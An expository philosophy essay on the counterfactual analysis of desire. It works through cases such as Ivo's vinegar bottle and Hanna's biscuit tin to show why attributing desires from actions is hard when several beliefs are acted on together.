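# Attributing desires from dispositions to act: the counterfactual analysis and the problem of actions based on several beliefs

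## What is attributed, and on what evidence

The counterfactual analysis of desire is a view in the philosophy of mind about what determines the object of a desire. On this view, an agent wants whatever its actions would bring about if the beliefs behind them were true. For example, a woman walks to an empty cupboard because she believes it contains tea. She gets nothing, but she would have got tea if her belief had been true, so she wanted tea. If the analysis works, what an agent wants follows from what it is disposed to do and what it believes. The main difficulty is that people usually act on several beliefs at once. The woman also believes that the kettle works and that the water is running, and it is unclear which of these beliefs an observer should suppose true, or how the observer could know what they are.

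### Belief, desire and content

Nora, named after an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), wants tea and believes that there is tea in the cupboard. Philosophers call both states propositional attitudes because each combines an attitude (wanting, believing) with a content that a that-clause can state. The content of her belief is that there is tea in the cupboard. The content of her desire is that she drinks tea, although in English she can simply say that she wants some. Attitude and content vary independently. For example, if Nora also believes that she will drink tea, that belief has the same content as her desire.

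People routinely predict what others will do from their beliefs and desires. *Propositional Attitudes*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who knows that Jay wants to avoid Sally and that Jay has just heard she will be at a party, and who therefore expects Jay to stay away. Attributing a desire on the basis of behaviour reverses this inference, going from action to attitude.

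Belief and desire differ in what ought to change when they fail to match the world. Philosophers call this difference "direction of fit", and Lauria and Deonna (2017) set out the usual reading of it in *The Nature of Desire*. If the cupboard is empty, Nora should give up her belief that it contains tea. If she has had no tea, that gives her no reason to give up her desire for it. She should instead change the world, starting perhaps by filling the kettle. So a belief has a truth condition, which is how the world must be for the belief to be true, and a desire has a satisfaction condition, which is how the world must be for the desire to be fulfilled. Satisfaction in this sense is not a feeling, so if Nora drinks her tea and finds it dull, her desire is still fulfilled.

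It is convenient to treat each content as a set of possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete way things might have been. This need not involve exotic metaphysics. In *Possible Worlds*, Stalnaker separates the ordinary belief that things might have gone differently from the far stronger doctrine he finds in David Lewis and calls extreme realism. Two yes-or-no questions about Nora's afternoon are enough to show how the method works. Each row below stands for the many worlds that share the same two answers.

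| World | Tea in the cupboard? | Nora drinks tea? |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | yes | yes |
| w2 | yes | no |
| w3 | no | yes |
| w4 | no | no |

The content of Nora's belief is the set of worlds {w1, w2}, and the content of her desire is {w1, w3}. Her belief is true if the actual world is in the first set, and her desire is fulfilled if it is in the second. In w2, there is tea in the cupboard but the kettle is broken, so her belief is true but her desire is unfulfilled. In w3, her belief is false, but a neighbour turns up with a flask and her desire is fulfilled.

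Beliefs about means fit the same scheme. Papineau (1993), in *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, says that the content of the belief that doing F will cause G is the set of worlds in which F does cause G. The content of Nora's belief that a trip to the cupboard will get her tea is therefore the set of worlds in which the trip does get her tea. Such beliefs affect action directly, whereas her belief about where the tea is affects it only through what it implies about means.

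Sets of worlds are coarse contents, because any two sentences that are true in exactly the same worlds have the same content. Lewis accepted this. Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation*, which expounds and defends Lewis's view, explains that Lewis used coarse contents to keep track of the causal roles of beliefs and desires, and left ordinary reports of belief to a second, messier scheme. Suppose Karl sees someone sneaking through the shadows, and does not recognise that it is Bernard. A bystander may truly report that Karl believes Bernard is sneaking about. But the content that best reflects the causal role of Karl's belief is only that the person in front of him is sneaking about.

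### Why dispositions

Nora's desire for tea shows in several ways. She tends to make a cup, and she feels an urge to make one when she can't. The thought of tea also pleases her and keeps coming back. According to an action-based theory of desire, only the tendency to act is essential, though the others often accompany it.

Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get", but people can also want things they aren't trying to get. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Janet craves a yellow mango but has run out of mangoes and is unwilling to go shopping. She wants a mango and isn't trying to get one, though she would get one if it were more convenient. The simple action-based theory therefore holds that to desire p is to be disposed to act so as to bring about p.

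A disposition to act is a tendency to do certain things in certain circumstances, whether or not those circumstances arise. A glass is fragile even while it sits on the shelf, and Janet is disposed to get a mango even while she sits on the sofa. Sleep, drugs or a competing desire can keep a disposition from showing. In *Getting what you want*, Grant and Phillips-Brown imagine Portia, who wants to buy a Porsche and is disposed to buy one, but doesn't because she also wants to avoid financial ruin. An observer who considered only her purchases would conclude that she is thrifty and miss her desire to buy a Porsche.

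Dispositions are harder to observe than attempts, though, because they concern what a person would do in circumstances that mostly never arise. If no fruit stall opens at Janet's door, for example, nobody sees what she would do if one did.

The simple theory also leaves out belief, and critics complain that it counts a tendency to stutter as a desire to stutter. Many philosophers therefore prefer a version on which to desire p is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring about p. The encyclopedia credits this version above all to Michael Smith. It also handles the case of Nora at the empty cupboard, since she believed the trip would get her tea. But it explains wanting tea through beliefs about getting tea, so it helps only someone who can already say what those beliefs are about. Stalnaker's formula, the model for the counterfactual analysis, refers instead to what the actions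 would tend to bring about if the agent's beliefs were true.

All these are forms of what Lauria and Deonna call the motivational conception of desire. They count Stalnaker and Smith among its holders, and they regard it as a dogma that philosophers since Hume have mostly assumed and seldom defended in detail. Its rival is the evaluative conception, which they trace back at least to Aristotle, and on which to want something is to see it in a positive light. They suggest that someone who says they want to see Juliet seems to express more than an inclination to go and see her. This objection has some force as a point about the everyday concept. But the inclination might still be enough to determine *what* the person wants, and the counterfactual analysis depends on that part of the motivational view.

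### Finding out what someone wants, and what makes it so

Evidence that Nora wants tea need not be what makes it true that she wants tea. A housemate can tell that she wants tea because she has said so, or because it is four o'clock and she always has tea at four, but neither fact makes it true. Rival theories of desire can agree on all the evidence. For example, a philosopher who identifies wanting tea with a readiness to take pleasure in it can accept Nora's walk to the kettle as excellent evidence that she wants tea, while denying that a disposition to walk there is any part of wanting it.

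Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, examines systems whose behaviour people can sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. Davidson (1974), in *Belief and the basis of meaning*, considers an interpreter who does not yet understand a speaker's language. The interpreter can't start from detailed information about what the speaker believes and intends, so must work out what the utterances mean and some of the speaker's beliefs at the same time.

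Grant and Phillips-Brown also use dispositions as evidence. They assume that if exactly the p-worlds would fulfil a desire, the person who has it is disposed to do what she believes will bring about p. They don't assume that desires *are* dispositions, and they allow that the link may be contingent or hold only for some kinds of agent. In their example, Millie is eating a cookie and sincerely says that she wants to drink some milk. She knows that the only milk in the refrigerator has gone off, and she is not disposed to drink it. If every world in which she drinks milk would fulfil her desire, she would be disposed to drink the spoiled milk. So her desire has a narrower satisfaction condition than her words suggest, even though what she said was true.

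An objector can answer that Millie resembles Portia: she is disposed to drink the spoiled milk, but her wish not to be sick keeps her from acting on it. Grant and Phillips-Brown reject this reading. Millie leaves the milk alone on either reading, so an onlooker cannot tell from her inaction alone whether she lacks the disposition or has it and doesn't act on it. The two readings attribute different desires to her.

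Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, asks what makes attributions true. He imagines an investigator who sets out to learn what Karl believes, desires and means, only from the complete physical facts about him. These cover every particle in Karl's body, his whole physical history, and what he would do in circumstances that never arise. Lewis uses the investigator to dramatise the question "how do the facts determine these facts?", rather than to ask how anyone could find out about Karl. A real investigator would also have a patchy record and a limited memory, but Lewis sets those obstacles aside as irrelevant. He treats Davidson's problem as the part of his own in which the interpreter already has Karl's beliefs as Karl would put them in his own language.

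Suppose a housemate can't decide whether Nora wants tea or just something hot. The housemate may have seen too little, in which case it would help to see Nora choose between tea and cocoa. But suppose that all the facts about Nora, including everything she would do in every circumstance, fit both attributions equally well. Lewis presupposes that two people who are alike in all physical respects cannot differ in what they believe or want, so on his view there would be nothing further to discover, and what Nora wants would be to that extent indeterminate.

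According to *Belief–desire psychology (2009)*, Stalnaker and Lewis both propose to reduce the content of attitudes by way of the psychology of belief and desire. Papineau asks the more basic question of why brain states should have contents at all. If beliefs and desires are inner causes of behaviour, one can label them with sets of worlds and predict behaviour from the labels, whether or not the states represent anything. Elliott is not troubled by this and attributes to Lewis a comparison with temperature. People assign numbers to temperatures because relations among the numbers mirror relations among the temperatures, but no temperature represents its number. Similarly, if one person's system of beliefs and desires normally causes more coffee-directed behaviour than another's, then other things equal the theorist assigns a higher value to the worlds in which the first person has coffee.

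Whichever of them is right about representation, no theorist can simply identify the object of a desire with its results, because, as Papineau points out, the results of acting on a desire include unintended ones. Nora's desire for tea leads to tea, but also to a steamed-up window and a dirty cup, which she didn't want. A theory of what makes it true that she wants tea has to distinguish the tea from the other results, and it can't do so by appealing to what she had in mind, since that is what it is meant to explain.

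### Ramsey's chicken

The idea of inferring content from the success of actions goes back to a remark about belief by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. He made it in the opening paper of *Facts and Propositions* (1927), a symposium with Moore. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* dates the "pragmatist tendency" of his philosophy of mind and language from that paper and mentions his reading of Peirce and Russell as its first inspiration.

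Ramsey observes that one can say a chicken believes a certain sort of caterpillar to be poisonous, and mean only that it avoids eating them because of unpleasant experiences in the past. He suggests that this behaviour is connected with poison in particular because it is "useful if, and only if, the caterpillars were actually poisonous". Avoiding the caterpillars saves the chicken from being ill if they are poisonous, but loses it a meal if they are harmless. In terms of possible worlds, the content of the belief is the set of worlds in which the avoidance is useful, which are exactly the worlds in which the caterpillars are poisonous. Ramsey generalises that any actions that are useful if and only if p might count as a belief that p, and that the belief is true if p.

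Ramsey says that an exact analysis of the relation would be very difficult, and he claims only that the pragmatist view "might well be held" to be correct for wordless beliefs. He then sets these beliefs aside because he would rather discuss beliefs that people express in words or other symbols and consciously assert or deny. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, reads this as an explicit claim that the approach should not extend to worded beliefs, but Ramsey states only a preference about subject matter. A few pages later he even says that the importance of beliefs in general lies in their causal properties, especially their effects. Still, he applies the formula about usefulness only to wordless beliefs, and he builds the content of other beliefs out of the names that occur in them.

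In 1990, J. T. Whyte extended Ramsey's account to all beliefs and replaced usefulness with the fulfilment of desire. According to Nanay, Whyte proposed that a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the action caused by the belief and a desire will fulfil that desire. This theory is now known as success semantics. To apply it, one must already know what the agent's desires are for, which Ramsey did not have to ask about the chicken.

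## The rule: what would happen if the agent's beliefs were true

The results of an agent's desires don't always show what the desires are for, because the agent may act on a false belief. Suppose Ivo comes in thirsty from the garden and pours himself a glass from a bottle on the kitchen table. He believes the bottle contains water, but it contains white vinegar. His desire leads him to drink a mouthful of vinegar and start coughing. He wanted neither of these results, and he didn't get the water he wanted.

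Unintended results, like Nora's dirty cup, are only part of the problem. When an agent has a false belief, its action may not produce what it wanted at all. *The Teleological Theory of Representation* calls the trouble with unintended results "disjunctivitis", because they would turn the object of a desire into a long disjunction. Ivo, for example, would want water or coughing or an emptier bottle. Theories that identify the object of a belief with its causes have the same trouble. A plastic ice-cream or a hologram can make someone believe that there is an ice-cream in front of them, but the object of that belief is not the disjunction "a real ice-cream or a plastic one or a hologram".

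Papineau contrasts two patterns of explanation that suggest a solution. In the first, a person desires G, believes that doing F will produce G, and so does F. This explains only the behaviour, and it applies to Ivo even though he got vinegar. The second pattern adds that the belief is true, and it explains why the person gets G. So if Ivo's belief about how to get what he wanted had been true, he would have got it, which is why the rule supposes that the belief is true.

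The same goes for Ivo's belief that the bottle contains water. If it is true, and he validly infers from it that pouring a glass will get him water, then his belief about means is true too. Papineau uses this point to extend the link between truth and success from beliefs about means to beliefs in general.

### Three versions of the rule

Robert Stalnaker stated the rule in *Inquiry* (1984), in a passage that Stanley quotes in *“Assertion” and Intentionality*. Stalnaker calls belief and desire "correlative dispositional states of a potentially rational agent" and defines each in terms of the other. An agent desires that p if it is disposed to act in ways that "would tend to bring it about that p" if its beliefs, whatever they are, were true. It believes that p if it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy its desires, whatever they are, if p and its other beliefs were true.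 Stalnaker adds a condition about what causes a belief, but this condition isn't part of the definition of desire.

Whyte gave a stricter version in "The Normal Rewards of Success" (1991), and Chandler (2006) quotes it in full in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*. On this version, a desire's fulfilment condition is whatever is "guaranteed to result from any action caused by that desire" if the beliefs that helped to cause the action are true. Papineau's principle (D) is almost the same, but he thinks it cannot fix the content of desires on its own, so his theory also appeals to biological purpose.

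Suppose the bottle does contain water, but it slips from Ivo's hand and breaks, so he gets nothing to drink even though his belief is true. Stalnaker's version allows for this, because pouring a glass from a bottle of water still *tends* to get people water. Whyte's version requires that water be *guaranteed*, which it is not unless Ivo has a further true belief that rules out the accident, and it is doubtful that people have a belief for every accident that could happen to them. But Stalnaker's looser version also lets in more outcomes that nobody wants. Pouring from a full bottle tends to spill a few drops, for example, so a spill would count as an outcome of the right kind.

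In one example in *Three Views of Language & the Mind*, Speaks (2003) asks what an act brings about in the *nearest* world where a belief is true, meaning the world that otherwise differs least from the actual one. The bottle didn't actually slip, so it doesn't slip in that world either. But the nearest world also includes many of the accidents that did happen. If Ivo woke the cat when he put the bottle down, he presumably wakes it there too.

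The versions also differ over which beliefs to suppose true. Stalnaker's covers all the agent's beliefs, whereas Whyte's and Papineau's cover only the operative ones, meaning those that combine with the desire to produce the action. Ivo's beliefs about the French Revolution play no part in his pouring a drink, so Whyte and Papineau can ignore them.

None of the three versions fits an agent who is only fairly confident. If Ivo thinks that the bottle probably contains water and takes the risk, he has no full belief whose truth would guarantee him a drink. Papineau discusses this difficulty for his parallel principle about the truth conditions of beliefs, and responds by restricting the principle to cases in which the agent holds the belief fully and the decision is not uncertain. The same restriction would help the rule for desires, but an observer would then have to ignore much of what people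 do.

### Applying the rule

Whyte's phrase "any action" means that one occasion is not enough. An observer has to consider what the agent would do in other states of belief as well. The rule then becomes a procedure with three steps:

1. List what the desire would lead the agent to do in several different belief states.
2. For each belief state, take the worlds in which the operative beliefs are true and the agent does what is on the list.
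3. Keep the outcomes that come about in all of these worlds.

On the afternoon with the vinegar, the observer considers the worlds in which the bottle contains water and Ivo drinks from it. This rules out the vinegar and the coughing as things he wanted. But in all those worlds Ivo drinks water, drinks a clear liquid, drinks in the kitchen and makes the bottle emptier. The observer can't tell from one occasion which of these Ivo wanted, and therefore adds two belief states that Ivo was not in.

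| What Ivo believes | What he does | What happens if his beliefs are true |
|---|---|---|
| The bottle contains water | Drinks from the bottle | He drinks clear water in the kitchen, and the bottle gets emptier |
| The bottle contains vinegar, and the kitchen tap works | Drinks from the tap | He drinks clear water in the kitchen |
| The bottle contains vinegar, the tap is off, and the garden pump gives cloudy but safe water | Drinks at the pump | He drinks cloudy water in the garden |

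The second row rules out the emptier bottle, since Ivo leaves the bottle alone when he thinks it contains vinegar. The third row rules out the clear liquid and the kitchen. He drinks water in every row, so drinking water remains a candidate.

Let T₁ be the set of worlds in which Ivo's beliefs in the first row are true and he does what the first row says, and let T₂ and T₃ be the corresponding sets for the other rows. A proposition remains a candidate if it is true in every world in all three sets, which means that it contains their union, T₁ ∪ T₂ ∪ T₃. Adding another belief state either enlarges the union or leaves it unchanged, so it may rule out candidates but cannot add any.

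The list never shrinks to a single candidate, however, because anything that follows from a remaining candidate also remains. If "Ivo drinks water" is on the list, so is "Ivo drinks something". To rule out this weaker candidate, the observer needs a different kind of evidence. Suppose Ivo believes that no water is available and that the only drink in the house is apple juice, and he leaves the juice alone. If he had simply wanted to drink something, he would have been disposed to drink the juice. Grant and Phillips-Brown reasoned the same way about Millie and the spoiled milk, and the argument has the same weakness here, since Ivo might want the juice but be saving it for a guest.

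The strongest survivor is the union, roughly the proposition that Ivo drinks water from the bottle, the tap or the pump. This is again a disjunction of results, but each result is now a way of drinking water. With more belief states, it comes closer to "Ivo gets water by doing something". That is still slightly too narrow, because if a friend put a glass to his lips unasked, Ivo would have what he wanted without having done anything to get it. So the content of his desire lies somewhere between the strongest survivor and the weaker ones, and the three steps don't determine exactly where.

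The rule also doesn't exclude side effects that Ivo expects from any drink of water, such as a trip to the toilet. Chandler doubts Whyte's principle because, if true beliefs are enough to bring about what an agent desires, they are at least sometimes enough to bring about much that the agent doesn't care about.

Some candidate desires remain indistinguishable whatever further belief states we consider. According to the philosophers Stalnaker follows, water is H₂O in every possible world, so any act that gets Ivo water in a world also gets him H₂O there. The rule therefore gives desires coarse contents, which don't distinguish wanting water from wanting H₂O, and Stanley reports that Stalnaker treats this as an argument for such contents.

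The procedure also assumes that the observer knows that all the listed acts come from the same desire. If Ivo goes to the pump to water his beans, that trip doesn't belong in the table, and including it would remove "Ivo drinks water" from the list. The observer must also know what Ivo believes. Speaks points out that the same disposition to act is compatible with wanting X and believing that the act will bring about X, or with wanting Y and believing that it will bring about Y. If Ivo had believed that the bottle contained vinegar, the same movements would have shown a desire for vinegar.

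### Keeping the act and changing the world

"What would happen if Ivo's belief were true" is ambiguous. It can mean what Ivo would do if the bottle contained water, and what would result. It can also mean what would result from his actual act, pouring a glass from that bottle and drinking it, if the bottle contained water. For Ivo the answers agree, because he would also pour and drink if the bottle contained water.

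The two tests give different results in Petra's case. She hears a creak, believes that there is a burglar downstairs, and creeps down with a poker to confront him. Nobody is there. If there had been a burglar, she would also have heard voices, lost her nerve and climbed out of the window. An observer who asks what Petra would do if there were a burglar therefore concludes that she wanted to get away. If the observer asks instead what her actual behaviour would lead to if there were a burglar, the answer is that she would confront him with a poker, which is what she was trying to do.

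The rule is much more plausible if it keeps the act fixed and changes only the world, and this also fits Stalnaker's wording better. His definition concerns what the agent *is* disposed to do, and the supposition that its beliefs are true applies only to the act's effects. This supposition is easy to confuse with the ones that dispositions themselves involve. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* suggests as a rule of thumb that a thing has a disposition if and only if a matching conditional is true. For example, salt is soluble because it will dissolve if someone puts it in water. Petra's disposition corresponds to the conditional that if she believed there was a burglar downstairs, she would creep down with a poker. A separate conditional covers what creeping down would lead to if there were a burglar. The rule doesn't need a third conditional about what Petra would do if there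 were a burglar.

In an extreme case, the believer would have to be very different for his belief to be true. Speaks imagines a man who believes that his brain is made entirely of silicon. If belief states are brain states, there is no possible world in which the man is in his actual brain state and his belief is true, because that state is a state of ordinary brain tissue. Speaks uses the case against Stalnaker's account of what beliefs are about, but it also shows why the rule for desires should not depend on what the believer would do in a world where he was right. Suppose the man stays away from magnets. It is hard to know what he would do if he had a silicon brain, and easier to judge whether staying away from magnets would protect a silicon brain.

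Decision theorists have a notation that keeps the act fixed in this way. Hoek (2022), in *Questions in Action*, treats an option as a function that assigns each possible world a value, which measures how much the agent would like the outcome the act would have there. In his example, Juliet finds a note saying that someone phoned and sounded upset. Only the last four digits of the caller's number are legible, and she recognises the number as Romeo's. Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal, in *Idle Questions*, assign illustrative values to her options. Going out to phone him is worth 5 if Romeo called and −1 if he didn't. Staying at home is worth −20 if he called and 0 if he didn't. Each act has a value in each case, whether or not Juliet would perform it there. The counterfactual analysis also needs an entry for each act in each case, but the entries must be plain outcomes, because the values already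 depend on what Juliet wants.

### When no world makes the beliefs true

When Ivo is thirsty, he believes the bottle on the table contains water. When he writes his shopping list, he leaves off vinegar because he believes the same bottle contains only vinegar. He has never considered the two beliefs together, and there is no possible world in which both are true.

This is a serious problem for Stalnaker's version, which uses only worlds where all of an agent's beliefs are true. If there are no such worlds, every proposition is true in all of them, because there are no exceptions. Ivo's drinking would then bring about water, vinegar and world peace, and Ivo would want all three. One could stipulate instead that nothing comes about when there are no such worlds, but then he would want nothing. Either way, inconsistent beliefs about one bottle would spoil the attribution of every desire he has.

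The definition of belief also fails for beliefs that are true in no possible world. Hoek holds that, when a decision raises the question a belief answers, acting on the belief involves passing over an option whenever another does better in every world where the belief is true. If there are no such worlds, every option trivially does worse than every other, so the believer would have to be disposed to pass over all of them.

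Whyte's and Papineau's versions are less vulnerable to this problem because they use only the beliefs that produce the action, and the belief behind the shopping list plays no part in the drinking. The three-step procedure also still works if an occasional belief state is inconsistent, because such a state adds no worlds to the union and so removes no candidates. But inconsistent beliefs sometimes produce an action together, and then restricting the rule to operative beliefs doesn't help.

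Stalnaker replies that an agent can be in several separate belief states at once. As Speaks explains it, someone may believe p and believe q without integrating the two, and so without believing that both are true. Stalnaker used the idea mainly to explain why people don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs, but it also applies to Ivo. He acts on one belief state when he is thirsty and another when he makes lists, and each is consistent. The observer assesses the drinking in worlds where the bottle contains water, and the list in worlds where it contains vinegar. The observer can then sensibly conclude that Ivo wants to drink water, and that he wants to have vinegar in the house without buying more than he needs.

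Hoek's story about Juliet gives a reason to accept separate belief states even where nothing is inconsistent. Juliet goes to see Romeo, gets no answer at the door, and rushes to a phone booth. She dials 212-529 and then realises that she can't remember the last four digits, although she recognised them on the note. Elga and Rayo draw the general lesson that different information is available to an agent for different purposes. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021) presents a decision theory in which a single state of mind consists of a family of credence functions (assignments of degrees of belief), each associated with a different kind of choice.

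An observer who accepts this has to know which belief state is guiding a given act. If the observer may pick freely, Ivo's drinking shows either a desire for water or a desire for vinegar, depending on the choice. In *Reasoning III (Fragmentation)*, Schwarz requires separate belief states to show up in behaviour, so that the best explanation of what the person does involves one belief in some contexts and a different one in others. Ivo meets this requirement. But judging which explanation is best already draws on views about what he wants, so an observer can't use the requirement to identify his beliefs before his desires.

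Norby objects in *Against fragmentation* that talk of such fragments doesn't refer to anything psychological in the contexts where philosophers usually invoke them. Hoek worries that beliefs would become too unpredictable if the conditions that activate them had nothing to do with their contents. For example, Mary eats beans every day because she thinks they will keep her healthy, but this belief explains her habit only if it guides her regularly. Hoek proposes instead that a belief guides action whenever the agent faces the question it answers. In the phone booth, Juliet needs to know the last four digits of Romeo's number, whereas at home she needed to know whose number ends in 6300.

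Kipper and colleagues reply that Hoek's principles for combining beliefs give the wrong result in the phone booth case. Juliet believes that the number starts with 212-529, as an answer to the question "What is Romeo's number?" She also believes that it ends in 6300, as an answer to the question "Does it end in 6300?" On Hoek's principles, she should therefore believe the whole number and be able to dial it. This counts against Hoek's account of which beliefs are active, but not against the original observation about Juliet, and an observer still needs some account of when a belief guides action.

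Separate belief states help less when a single belief is necessarily false, because that belief can't be divided into consistent parts. Suppose a man tiling a floor of seven rows of eight squares believes that seven times eight is 54, and so brings home 54 tiles. There is no possible world in which he is right, although it is natural to say that his floor would have been covered if he had been. Stalnaker's answer in arithmetical cases is that the belief is really about the sentence "seven times eight is 54", which is true in some worlds where its words mean something else.

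Speaks develops an objection to this from the philosopher Hartry Field. If a sentence expresses a necessary truth, its truth follows from what it means, and likewise for the falsity of a sentence that expresses a necessary falsehood. The tiler knows what "seven times eight is 54" means, so there is no world in which his belief about its meaning and his belief in its truth are both correct. Stalnaker could put even these two beliefs in separate belief states, but it is doubtful that someone who reads, understands and accepts the sentence has divided his mind in that way. Also, in a world where "54" means 56, the 54 tiles he brought home would still leave two squares bare.

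### Outcomes the agent believes certain

An outcome the agent thinks is inevitable raises a different problem. Ivo believes that the sun will set this evening, whatever else he believes about bottles and pumps. The sun therefore sets in every world in T₁, T₂ and T₃. If the third step kept everything true in those worlds, the rule would imply that he drinks in order to make the sun set.

Stalnaker's "bring it about" and Whyte's "result from" are meant to exclude this, but the procedure needs a test for what an act brings about. One test is to compare what happens in each world with what would have happened there if the agent had done nothing. By this test, Ivo's act brings about his drinking water but not the sunset, which would have happened anyway. The observer has to hold the world fixed and vary the act, which is another reason to keep the agent's act separate from the world in which its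 effects occur.

But the comparison removes some outcomes that the agent wants. Suppose Ivo believes his sister will soon arrive with a jug and make sure he drinks some water whatever he does. He still wants water, but he sits down and whistles. If his belief is true, he will get water whether or not he whistles, so whistling doesn't bring it about. Dropping the comparison and counting everything sure to follow would make whistling as good a sign of wanting water as walking to the tap. While he believes his sister will do this, nothing he does shows whether he wants water or is indifferent to it.

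The other belief states do distinguish them. If Ivo thought his sister wasn't coming, he would go to the tap, and he has that disposition even while he sits and whistles. This works only if there is some belief state in which the agent would think the outcome depended on its actions. Someone who hopes yesterday's letter arrived safely may believe it is now too late to make any difference. An observer would have to consider what that person would do if they thought they could still affect yesterday's post, and it is far from clear that there is a definite answer.

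## Why one belief for each desire is not enough

The examples of Nora and Ivo made the rule look simpler than it is, because each focused on one belief. The rule gave the right answers only because the observer tacitly assumed that the agent's other beliefs, such as Nora's belief that the kettle worked, were also true.

If we forbid the observer to do this, we get a version of the counterfactual analysis that relies on one-to-one pairing. This is the assumption that each desire acts with exactly one belief, and each belief with exactly one desire. Suppose that desire D and belief B cause act A, with no help from any other belief or desire. The one-belief version then makes two claims:

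- The content of D is what A would bring about in every world where B is true.
- The truth condition of B is whatever would guarantee that A fulfils D.

Some philosophers' formulas suggest that each desire is paired with one belief, though few philosophers would defend that view. Whyte's principle about belief, as Chandler states it, concerns one belief B, one desire D and "the action A which B and D would combine to cause". Papineau's pattern for explaining why people get what they want also contains just one belief, about what some behaviour will produce. Whyte's principle about desire, by contrast, mentions beliefs in the plural.

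### The biscuit tin

Hanna wants a biscuit. She believes the biscuits are in the tin (B1) and the tin is in the kitchen (B2), so she goes to the kitchen to open the tin. For simplicity, suppose the tin is either in the kitchen or in the car, and holds either biscuits or buttons.

| Row | B1: the biscuits are in the tin | B2: the tin is in the kitchen | What happens when she goes to the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
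| 1 | true | true | She opens the tin and gets a biscuit |
| 2 | true | false | She finds no tin |
| 3 | false | true | She opens the tin and finds buttons |
| 4 | false | false | She finds no tin |

Hanna gets a biscuit only in row 1, where both beliefs are true. Suppose the observer matches her desire with B1 alone. B1 is true in rows 1 and 2, so the observer keeps only the outcomes that occur in both. This rules out getting a biscuit, which doesn't happen in row 2. The only outcome left is that she is in the kitchen, so the observer concludes that she wanted to be in the kitchen.

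Matching the desire with B2 alone gives a different answer. B2 is true in rows 1 and 3, and in both rows Hanna is standing in the kitchen with an open tin, so the observer concludes that she wanted to open the tin. The one-belief version therefore gives two accounts of what she wanted, depending on which belief the observer picks, and neither involves biscuits.

Considering more belief states doesn't help, because they can only remove candidate desires from the list. If she thought the tin was in the car, she would go to the car, which rules out a desire to be in the kitchen. If she thought the biscuits were in a paper bag, she would leave the tin alone, which rules out a desire to open it. The observer is left with something like a desire to move about the house.

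This failure doesn't always show in the version of the rule that uses nearest worlds. If the tin really is in the kitchen, it stays there when the observer supposes B1 true, and Hanna gets her biscuit. But this result depends on where the tin actually is.

| How things actually are | Result if B1 were true | Result if B2 were true | Result if both were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biscuits in the tin, tin in the kitchen | a biscuit | a biscuit | a biscuit |
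| Biscuits in the tin, tin in the car | nothing | a biscuit | a biscuit |
| Buttons in the tin, tin in the kitchen | a biscuit | buttons | a biscuit |
| Buttons in the tin, tin in the car | nothing | buttons | a biscuit |

Suppose the tin contains buttons and is in the kitchen, and Hanna's brother carries it out to the car while she is coming down the stairs. An observer who uses only B1 must say that she wanted a biscuit at the top of the stairs and no longer wanted one at the bottom. Nothing in Hanna has changed, so this can't be right. Only the last column gives the same answer in every row.

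The table also shows why one-belief examples seem so convincing. When only one of the agent's beliefs is false, correcting it produces what the agent wanted. Most stories about a single mistake are of this kind.

Making just one of an agent's beliefs true can turn success into failure. *Still Unsuccessful* (González de Prado Salas 2018) gives the example of a traveller who believes that the four o'clock train leaves at five, but catches it because his watch is an hour fast. He sets out when the watch shows a quarter to five. If the watch had been right and the train had still left at four, he would have missed it. If both beliefs had been true, he would have caught it. An observer who considered only the belief about the watch would conclude that the traveller wanted to reach the station after the train had gone.

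### Shared beliefs and shared acts

One-to-one pairing also fails in the other direction, because one belief can combine with several desires. In *Success Semantics*, Shojaeenejad (2017) imagines someone who believes that the shop near home is a bakery. When he wants bread, this belief combines with beliefs about the opening hours, the price of a loaf and the money in his pocket, and he walks to the shop. When he wants to learn a bread recipe, it combines with the belief that a friend works there, and he phones the friend.

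If the observer matched the belief only with the desire for bread, the belief's truth condition would be too weak, because a supermarket that sold bread would fulfil that desire as well as a bakery. If the observer matched it only with the desire for the recipe, a baking school that sold nothing would be enough. The belief that the shop is a bakery has to serve both desires, which helps to distinguish it from the belief that the shop sells bread. Whyte's principle allows for this, since it requires a true belief to guarantee the fulfilment of *any* desire it would combine with.

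This is a smaller problem for the rule for desires, because the observer can start from a desire and ask which beliefs the person acted on along with it. But the observer can't infer the desire from the belief alone. Someone who learns only that the man is acting on his belief about the bakery can't tell whether he wants bread or a recipe. Seeing him walk there rather than phone is some evidence that he wants bread, although he might be going to ask for the recipe in person, or to get both.

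An act that serves two desires creates another problem. Suppose that Hanna goes to the kitchen because she wants a biscuit and also wants to talk to her brother, and she believes that there are biscuits in the kitchen and that her brother is there. If all the beliefs she acts on are true, she will get a biscuit and talk to her brother. On this evidence, both outcomes count as things each desire is for, so her desire for a biscuit looks like a desire for a biscuit and a conversation.

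Other belief states can separate the two desires. If Hanna thought that her brother was out and still went to the tin, she would get a biscuit without a conversation, so the observer could rule out conversation as the object of the desire that sent her. The case is harder if she is so comfortable on the sofa that neither desire alone would get her up. She then stays where she is when she thinks that her brother is out. The observer has to consider easier circumstances, such as a plate of biscuits within reach, much as Janet's desire for a mango would show if a fruit stall opened at her door.

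If neither desire would produce an act without the other in any circumstances, however easy, the rule gives both desires the same content. This is less of a defect than it seems. Suppose Hanna would reach for a biscuit only in company, and would seek company only over a biscuit. Judging from her dispositions, there seems to be little reason to count two desires rather than one desire for a biscuit in company.

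### Beliefs that produce action alone

The biscuit problem arises when several beliefs produce an action together, so one might try to consider only cases in which a belief produces an action alone. *The Teleological Theory of Representation* discusses this proposal and refers to a 1988 work by the philosopher D. H. Mellor. On this proposal, a belief's truth condition would be whatever guarantees success when that belief produces an action alone. No other beliefs would be involved, so there would be no need to suppose them true.

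Papineau replies that only beliefs about means can produce actions in this way. B1 and B2 lead Hanna to act only through the conclusion they imply about means, that going to the kitchen and opening the tin will get her a biscuit. Given that she wants a biscuit, her belief in this conclusion (call it M) is enough to make her go, without any other belief.

So the escape provides a truth condition for M, but not for B1, B2, or most of the other things people believe. The observer also cannot easily infer B1 or B2 from M, because Hanna infers M from both together, and M may well be false if only one of them is true. We therefore still have to consider her other beliefs when we ask how M depends on B1.

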